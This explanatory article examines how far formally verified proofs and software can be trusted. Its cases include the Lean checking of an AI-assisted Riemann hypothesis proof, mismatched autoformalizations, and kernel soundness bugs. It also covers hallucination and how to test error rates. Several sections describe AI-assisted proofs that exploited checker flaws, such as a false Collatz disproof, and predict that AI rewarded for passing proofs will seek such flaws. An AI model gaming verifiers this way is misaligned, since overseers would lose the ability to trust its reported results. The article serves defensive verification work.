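**The statement.** Alpöge did not write his own version of the hypothesis. He used Mathlib's, which came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The crucial line of his code declares that `riemannHypothesis` has the type `RiemannHypothesis`. By a naming convention that Loeffler and Stoll explain, the small letter marks a proof and the capital marks a statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is that for every complex number $s$,

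$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for all } n \in \mathbb{N},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, as it should. The third is needed because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function is undefined.

The remaining risk is a mistake in the definition of $\zeta$, which would change the meaning of the whole line. Experts in Lean and number theory have read that definition. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved several classical facts about the function, including Euler's result that $\zeta(2) = \pi^2/6$ and an equation relating $\zeta(s)$ to $\zeta(1-s)$. A wrongly defined function would be unlikely to satisfy them all.

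Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of other people had compiled them and obtained the same export. Maier reports that another build, in a sandbox with no network connection, also produced the same export.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also compared the compiled library files with the official copies. The 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries matched byte for byte. This comparison would have exposed any change to Mathlib that made `RiemannHypothesis` mean something easier to prove.

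**The theorem and its axioms.** Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The five theorems here depend on three, all standard in Lean:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets people treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty.

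A gap left with `sorry` would have appeared as an extra axiom in the same list. Mathematicians routinely use the equivalents of all three axioms, so relying on them adds no unusual assumptions to a proof.

The community then wrote a challenge file containing the five statements and importing only Mathlib. Two separate tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorems were the ones in the challenge. Both the library comparison and these tools would catch a swapped definition, but the tools give stronger evidence because they test the statement in the exported proof itself.

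**The kernels.** Lean's own kernel rechecked the compiled files one by one and accepted all 175,187. The other checkers finished the same evening:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | full export | accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | full export | accepted in about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled files | accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second attempt |

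The five files that needed a second attempt contained long calculations that exceeded lean4lean's default step limit. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche had also stopped without a result because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Stopping early isn't evidence of a mistake, but it leaves the check unfinished, so somebody has to run the checker again or use another one.

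These runs matter more than usual because the files compiled under Lean 4.33.1, which has the bug that Trail of Bits described. Maier notes that some of the code also uses tactics that skip Lean's ordinary checks before the kernel stage, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Checkers that share no code with Lean's kernel can catch a proof that exploits a kernel bug.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reports a separate check that started from the original archive. He compiled the proof, checked its axioms and replayed it through Lean's kernel and nanoda, finishing without errors on November 21. Nanoda processed 1,484,729 items in his run, far more than the 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the source, because Lean generates many auxiliary ones.

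Both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to write. Relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would be a serious problem, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and anyone can repeat the runs without an AI. Sutherland offers the export as a 7.7-gigabyte download, and the con-leche check requires a few commands and a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

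In a joint statement on November 21, the developers and users of Lean and its library announced "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to each of Buzzard's four questions. It also lists con-ron, a second checker with a proof of its own soundness, among those that checked the export.

The published accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the full export. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had done so. Maier, describing the following morning, lists that run as unfinished, along with a run of the "paranoid" kernel and the last stages of Comparator's run. These kernels use only one processor thread, so a proof of this size takes them many hours. Neither account gives a final result for the paranoid kernel or for Comparator's kernel stages.

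This leaves little real doubt. The official kernel had already accepted every file separately, and several other kernels had accepted the whole proof. Comparator had also completed a full run on a theorem that builds on this one, known as Robin's inequality. For every whole number $n$ above 5,040, it puts a limit on the sum of the numbers that divide $n$:

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n$$

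Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$, and $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below the limit of about 39,878. Someone had already formalized the step from the Riemann hypothesis to this inequality, and combining it with Alpöge's code gave a complete proof.

Robin's inequality is also useful to readers who distrust Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$. Mathematicians have long known that the inequality holds for all these numbers only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. These readers could therefore read the formal statement about divisors instead, and deduce the hypothesis from it by the published argument. The proof of the inequality would still stand even if the definition of $\zeta$ were wrong.

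### What people read and what nobody read

People read the definition of the hypothesis, the statements of the other four theorems and the short file that connects them to the rest. They searched the source for `sorry`, for new axioms and for commands that bypass the kernel, and found none. Nobody has read all 17 million lines, which have no comments. Reading them all at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

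Alpöge has not read them all either, and he wrote in his announcement that he had yet to master large parts of the argument. He had guided Claude to a promising approach, and Claude supplied much of the later mathematics. The announcement also put the length of a prose version at more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. If people had been relying on Alpöge's word, the joke would have been a reason to doubt the rest of what he wrote, but it made no difference to the proof because the checkers used only the code.

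*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) begins to explain how the argument works. It divides the proof into a difficult estimate of certain sums over primes and a more familiar piece of analysis that derives the hypothesis from that estimate. The team that wrote the paper had a kernel check the second part separately, with the estimate as an assumption. For the estimate itself, they read selected passages of the code and checked only some of the steps one by one.

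Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright, so the draft is still far from a proof. The Lean code contains the missing steps, and the kernels have checked them, but nobody has yet written them in a form a mathematician could follow.

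## Making sure the right claim was proved and the checker is sound

People can draw a false conclusion from a proof that has passed every check. The formal theorem may differ from the claim they had in mind, or the formal proof may differ from the argument in the paper they read. Occasionally the checker is wrong. All three problems came up in 2026, and each needs different precautions.

### When the formal statement is not the intended claim

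Even a famous theorem that fits on one line is easy to misstate. On his Xena blog, Buzzard gave the example of a short piece of Lean code that defines a statement called `FermatsLastTheorem`. The statement is that if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for any natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers, but the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. The code still compiles, because a statement has to make sense to compile but doesn't have to be true.

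This mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound kernel will reject every attempt to prove the statement, and someone will eventually ask why. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is worse. Suppose an author requires positive numbers but also adds the condition $c < a$ when they meant $a < c$. Then $a^n$ alone is larger than $c^n$, so $a^n + b^n$ can never equal $c^n$. The theorem now has a very short proof that every kernel will accept, but that proof doesn't settle Fermat's problem.

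A successful proof is therefore evidence against only some misstatements. This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized with AI. Groups describe symmetries, and the finite simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

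The formal statement is only about five lines long, but it refers to the families and the exceptions by name, and Lean needs a definition of each. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. The definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of it. A reader can skip the proofs, but about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

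A proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that its list leaves no group out. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But the proof doesn't protect against a list that is too long. If the definition of an infinite family were loose enough to include every simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. A reader with limited time should probably check the definitions of the families first, because a sporadic definition that picks out a single group can add only one wrong entry.

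Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38, or 13%, whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. But a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves its main theorem.

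AI models are not yet dependable judges of whether a formal statement is faithful to the original. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, could not find any without a fatal error. Meta's team had tested for faithfulness mainly by asking other AI models.

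The usual theorem-proving benchmarks don't measure whether a model can write a faithful formal statement either. As Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation*, these benchmarks give the model a fixed statement to prove.

Settling the statement before anyone looks for a proof is a useful precaution. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts each formal statement with a gap in place of the proof. An AI reviewer compares the draft with the source passage and sends it back until the two match. The system then locks the statement so the proving model can't replace it with something easier. Locking helps even if the reviewer is unreliable, because any mistakes in the statement weren't introduced to make it provable.

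A person should still read the main statement, and preferably write it. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* uses as little AI help as possible for top-level statements, so that any errors in them will be random. Quick tests with extreme values can also reveal errors. Putting zeros into the faulty version of Fermat's theorem would have exposed the mistake in seconds.

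### When the formal proof is not the written one

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow, a smooth flow with a suitable outside force can break down within a finite time. OpenAI released a paper together with Lean code produced by *autoformalization*, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the code confirms only the theorem, though many readers would take it as confirmation of the paper.

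They start with a much smaller example, the true claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ the expression is 1, but this factorization gives −1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the code compiled. The user now had a checked theorem and an incorrect written proof, and could easily have believed that Lean had verified both.

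This happens because the model reads the written proof, drafts Lean code and revises it until the kernel accepts it. The kernel tests whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing tests whether the code follows the written argument. If a written step is wrong or awkward to formalize, the model can get its code accepted by using a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation $N$ (a kind of derivative) and bounds the result of undoing it. Let $\|G\|_r$ be the largest value reached by a function $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give, for some constants $C_m$ and $K_m$,

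$$\|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}$$

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of $F$. The paper's reasoning is short enough to follow. Break $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. Up to constant factors, taking $m$ derivatives enlarges a wave by $(1+|k|)^m$ at most, and undoing $N$ enlarges it by another $1+|k|$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave's original size is at most $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Multiplying these together gives

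$$(1+|k|)^m \cdot (1+|k|) \cdot (1+|k|)^{-(m+4)} = (1+|k|)^{-3}$$

The frequencies here are two-dimensional, so the sum over all of them is finite for any power above 2, and 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative and gets a power of 4. The paper's bound therefore looks right, and the mismatch is not a sign of a mistake. But the kernel checked only the weaker bound, so people have to confirm the paper's stronger one.

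The other difference, which is harder to bridge, is in a bound that helps show that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical. The paper bounds a certain integral using one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean bound also involves a second measure, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The paper's proof relies on a published theorem about a particular operator, while the Lean proof uses more elementary tools instead. Anyone who wants to rely on the paper's version of this step has to check it as they would any other written proof.

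Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. This is compatible with OpenAI's description of the code as formalizations "of the results presented in" the paper, which need not use the same arguments as the paper.

### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues then prove that no program can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists polynomial equations, each with a parameter $n$ and some unknowns. For one of them, the author defines $n_e$ as the smallest $n$ for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets $r = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The remark is trivial if $r$ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every $n$, neither $n_e$ nor $r$ exists, and a faithful translator should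 not translate the remark.

The equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ always has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. However, Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore make $n_e = 0$ and $r = 1$, and Lean would accept the remark because $(1+1)^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$. Lean would have checked a true statement, but the author's definition would still not specify a number.

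Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no program can always determine whether $n_e$ exists. They use an earlier result that, for any computer program, some polynomial equation in nine unknowns has a solution for $n$ exactly when the program stops on input $n$. If the equation has no solution for some $n$, the program runs forever on that input. Deciding whether such an input exists is harder than the *halting problem*, which asks whether a program stops on one given input. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve even the halting problem in every case. Bastounis and colleagues build translation problems of unlimited difficulty by adding further layers of "for every number" and "there is a number".

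The theorem is correct but has little bearing on whether a particular translation can be trusted. It rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but allows one that sometimes answers "I don't know". A translator could also add the condition "if $n_e$ exists", or ask the author to prove that it does, as mathematicians normally do before using such a definition. The two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code, which are unrelated to the halting problem, are better evidence of a practical problem.

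Readers who need only the theorem can ignore the dispute, but anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in their own work should either cite the Lean version or check the written one. Comparing the two versions is slow, though AI can help find where they may differ. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it located each mismatch in a little over three minutes, and they then worked through the details by hand.

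This confusion didn't arise at first with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because he released no paper that the code could seem to confirm. But it will arise with any prose account of the proof, including Rubinstein's draft. A kernel's acceptance of the Lean code is no evidence that a particular page of the prose is right. Having an AI model translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the translation.

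### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and the separate checker nanoda accepted it.

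The disproof was invalid. De Moura's account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces it to a missing check in the kernel. While processing a certain kind of nested definition, the kernel built a simplified version that dropped part of the original. It never checked the dropped part, so an author could hide an invalid expression there. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, someone could have used the same bug to "prove" the conjecture too. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

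Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but an unrelated flaw meant it didn't verify a name in one kind of expression. The disproof used the part that Lean's kernel didn't check to hide an expression that the old version of nanoda would wrongly accept. Nanoda's developers had fixed their flaw a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

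Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both flaws were found around the same time because models had become good enough to find them. Widely used precautions would not have been enough by themselves. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could get a false proof past Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs.

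The warning sign in the disproof was that its author had to use a program to send the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's ordinary front end, which processes code before it reaches the kernel, would have caught the invalid expression. Code that bypasses the front end deserves a closer look because it skips a layer of checking, though its author may have an honest reason for doing this.

### How common checker flaws are

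The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) reported that exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used Comparator. After the Collatz bug, the developers looked for more problems. The Lean (2026) release notes for August 10 list fixes for five soundness flaws, including the Collatz bug and Hulin's, and for a sixth possible flaw. Two of the five could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

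The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September worked differently and didn't rely on a kernel error. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. For one function that cuts up text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's logical definition, which produced a contradiction. Such a proof is easy to spot because Lean's list of the axioms it uses contains an extra one, which amounts to assuming that the compiled result is correct. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such axiom, so it didn't use this method.

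Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, among many others. Agda's developers keep a public list of reported ways to prove a contradiction. The list had 9 open and 74 closed entries when *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* appeared.

These numbers don't measure how many accepted theorems are false. An honest author is unlikely to hit an obscure flaw by accident, and the post could not name a case in which one had misled somebody. It predicts that such cases will become more likely as AI systems are rewarded for proofs that pass. This is reasonable because a search can find flaws that ordinary use never triggers, as with LEDA's checker.

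### When independent checkers fail together

Two independent checkers would rarely accept the same wrong proof by chance. But someone searching for flaws can find one in each checker and build a single proof that exploits both, as in the Collatz disproof.

The risk depends on the chance that all the checkers have exploitable flaws. Suppose each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a capable model could find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two checkers both have one is 1%, and for three checkers it is 0.1%. The real risk is somewhat lower, because a single proof must be able to exploit the flaws in every checker. But if the second checker copies the first one's code, including its flaws, the chance that both have one stays at 10%.

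Lean4lean's developers had carried the official kernel's method for handling the relevant definitions over into another language, and lean4lean had the same flaw. Running it alongside the official kernel would not have helped catch the Collatz disproof. The disproof could pass Nanoda only because of a second, unrelated flaw, which is why de Moura still considers independent checkers worthwhile.

Checkers can also share a flaw if their programmers misread the same rule, or if one AI model wrote them all. Using more kernels doesn't help with a misstated theorem, because every kernel checks the same wrong statement. People who use several checkers should choose ones with different authors and methods, keep them up to date, and save the exported proof. If someone later finds a flaw in a checker, they can run the corrected version on the same file to see whether the proof still passes.

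Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to do this for parts of Lean's kernel, which found and fixed one soundness bug. Yet lean4lean still had the Collatz flaw two years later, presumably in a part that the proofs did not cover. Con-leche's soundness proof goes further because it covers every theorem that con-leche accepts. That proof needs a checker too, but people can examine it more closely than millions of lines of new mathematics.

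### Verified software that failed outside its proof

Another weakness of proofs about software is that they often cover only part of the program. The AI-written Lean version of zlib came with a proof that decompression undoes compression. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked Claude to look for bugs. It used *fuzzing*, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes.

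After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. A calculation there could overflow, making the runtime reserve a tiny block of memory and then write far more data than the block could hold.

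The result supports the use of proof, since the verified part held up under heavy attack. But users run the whole program, and someone who had heard only that it was "proved correct" would not have known that a small file could crash it.

A theorem's conditions can also hide a bug. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its developers had announced Lean proofs that 62 of the basic instructions it handles match the official specification of RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Gunton ran the standard's ordinary test suite, and the system passed 62 of 64 tests. One failure involved an instruction the developers had never implemented, and the other involved a jump instruction they had verified.

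The jump instruction adds two numbers to get an address and then sets the last binary digit of the result to zero. SP1 left out the second step. If the numbers were 1,000 and 5, the correct address would be 1,004, but SP1 would compute 1,005 and reject it for not being a multiple of 4. The Lean theorem didn't reveal the bug because it assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded every case where the missing step mattered. The proofs also showed only that the steps SP1 accepts are right, not that it accepts every right step, although the announcement used the word "correctness".

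Compilers almost never produce such addresses, so the practical effect may be small. But anyone who read the theorem could have spotted the problem, because the proof doesn't cover cases that violate the theorem's conditions. The remedy is to list those conditions and test the program on inputs that violate them.

### What must still be trusted

Someone who relies on a formally proved theorem still takes several things on trust:

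- **The axioms and rules do not contradict one another.** Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the first would therefore produce one in the second.
- **The formal statement and its definitions mean what readers think they mean.**
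- **Lean converts the statement correctly.** People read Lean's convenient notation, but the kernel works with a more basic language, and a program called the elaborator converts one into the other. Gunton points out that a bug in the elaborator can't make the kernel accept a contradiction. It could, however, lead the kernel to check a valid proof of a different statement.
- **At least one of the checkers that accepted the proof was right to do so.**
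- **The computer ran that checker properly.** This includes the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

Verified software adds further assumptions. The specification must describe what users need, the theorem's conditions must hold in practice, and the unverified parts must work. The version of the program in the proof must also match the one that runs. SP1's developers, for example, had to extract its rules from one programming language and convert them into Lean.

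The hardware must also behave as the proof assumes. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that could let programs read data that should have been off limits to them. Formal proofs gave no protection against these flaws because people's models of the processors left out some of what the processors did.

Everyone who uses Lean depends on the same kernel and axioms, so many people have a reason to look for flaws in them. But each program rests on different assumptions, and the people who rely on that program may be the only ones with a reason to check them.

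## Measuring how often a model is wrong when no proof is possible

Nobody can prove that a scan shows no tumour, so a hospital that uses a scan model has to rely on the model's error rate. A learned model can have an error rate of zero on some tasks, although people often say that learned models are never perfectly accurate. For example, a tiny network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1, can compute $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Training can find this network, and checking all four possible inputs confirms that it is always right about whether both are 1.

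Scan models make mistakes for particular reasons. Someone who knows the reason for a mistake can tell whether more data or a better model would help.

### Where errors come from

Sometimes the input doesn't settle the answer. Suppose that 30% of patients whose scans show a certain faint shadow have a tumour. A model that sees only the scan can do no better than answer "no tumour" for all of them, and it will be wrong about 30%. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve with the given inputs. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the right answer to input $x$ is yes, the best method always picks the likelier answer, and its error rate is

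$$\text{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\,[\min(\eta(X),\, 1 - \eta(X))]$$

If the shadow appears on 5% of scans and the other 95% can be classified with certainty, the Bayes error is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. No amount of training on scans can bring a model's error rate below that. Adding the result of a blood test that helps tell the two groups of patients apart could lower the limit, because the model would have more information about each patient.

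Researchers can estimate the Bayes error by asking many people to label each case and using the share who say yes in place of $\eta(x)$. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) compares such estimates with the error rates of the best models. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses 10,000 small photographs to show that the method can mislead. About 50 people labelled each photograph, and their disagreements implied a minimum error rate above the 0.05% that a network had already achieved. The labellers saw only shrunken copies, so they had doubts that the official labels, which in effect came from the full-size originals, didn't reflect. Having too few labellers biases the estimate downward, and with one label per photograph it is zero because nobody can disagree.

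A model can also do worse than the Bayes error because it was trained on too few examples. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from a limited amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only if the date appears in its training text.

More examples don't help if the model can't represent the right rule. No straight line can separate the points inside a circle from those outside, however many points it is fitted to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 1980s, when language models often predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should lead to "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should lead to "his mind". Such a model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered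 two or three when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word before answering, correctly counted one.

Wrong labels are another cause. If the radiologists who labelled the training scans always mistook one kind of cyst for a tumour, a model that learned perfectly from them would repeat the mistake and still get a perfect score on any test that the same radiologists labelled. And some questions have a definite answer that takes too much computing to find, such as what an encrypted message says.

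### Why language models make up facts

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they state plausible falsehoods. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that ordinary training causes hallucination even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

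They compare writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and uses a language model to sort them. The model assigns each statement a probability, and the sorter accepts the statement if the probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{sorting error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

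Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones, so the fraction is small when the false statements far outnumber the valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*, as the difference between how often the model's statements pass the threshold and how often real ones do.

Suppose 20% of the true statements are about birthdays that don't appear in the model's training text. The sorter rejects them, because the model has no data that would make it rate the right date above the wrong ones. True statements make up half the mix, so the sorter is wrong on 10% of it. Doubling this gives 20%, so the model should state a false birthday about 20% of the time. That rate is plausible because a calibrated model mentions birthdays about as often as its training text does, and when it has to guess a date, it will be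 wrong 364 times in 365.

Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small. The model is trained to predict the next word. If it gave statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

Nobody can count the facts that a text leaves out, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear exactly once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next fact will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this *singleton rate*, $s$, to show that for random facts, after $N$ training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

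$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5%. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 18% of its answers will be wrong. With only a million examples the third term grows to 12%, and the formula guarantees an error rate of just 8%.

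These figures are minimums, and the real rate can be much higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* article by the same team, notes that models have often invented references to books and articles. The formula predicts few such errors, because most publications appear in many places and their singleton rate should be low. The team suggests that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

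A model can decline to answer, so the argument doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because it doesn't imitate ordinary text. Later stages of training can make a language model behave more like this program.

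*Innovation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, in its mathematical framework, a model that goes beyond its training data must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however much data it has. This is convincing for birthdays, where nothing distinguishes a new true statement from a new false one, but less so for arithmetic, because a calculator correctly answers sums that nobody has written down before.

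*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that declines every question never hallucinates, so what matters is how many questions it can answer reliably. People should therefore ask both what share of questions a model answers and what share of those answers are wrong.

A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives wrong answers, because it counts a wrong answer and a declined question the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many mistakes. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got 76% wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong.

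The *Nature* article reports an experiment on the same test in which four models answered each question twice and declined if they judged their two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users would welcome that change, but a developer competing on accuracy alone would reject it. The team suggests stating the penalty for an error in the question. If declining earns 75% of a point, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When declining earned at least that much, all four models guessed so often that they would have scored better by declining every question.

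### A perfect score on a finite test

A model can get everything right on one test and still make mistakes on related ones. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The same entry lists 98.5% and 95.8% on the two older ARC-AGI tests.

A flawless test result does not establish that the model's error rate is zero on further tasks of the same kind. A model that is wrong once in 100,000 cases has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 random cases without a mistake. A test of any length would probably miss errors that are rare enough.

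Testing amounts to a proof only when the population is small enough to test in full. The network with two inputs, for example, has only four possible cases. A hospital can't list every scan its model will ever read, so it can only test a sample, which is enough to show that the error rate is probably below some limit.

### Running the test

A test that supports such a limit has four steps:

1. Define the population of cases, the exact system and what counts as an error.
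2. Draw cases at random from that population, leaving out any that developers used to build or tune the model.
3. Get the right answers from people who haven't seen the model's answers.
4. Count the errors and compute a *confidence bound*, a limit on the true error rate from a method that is right in a stated share of cases, usually 95%.

The definition has to cover both the model and the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A hospital that tests a model in one setup and installs it in another doesn't know the error rate of the installed version. The same is true if the patients change, which is a form of *distribution shift*.

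Fresh cases matter because developers usually try many versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 random cases. There is a 53% chance that at least one version makes at most one mistake. A developer who reports only that version will claim an error rate of 1% or less. Testing the chosen version again on new cases would reveal the problem.

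If the people who label the cases see the model's answers first, they may accept some of its mistakes. The measured error rate will then be too low.

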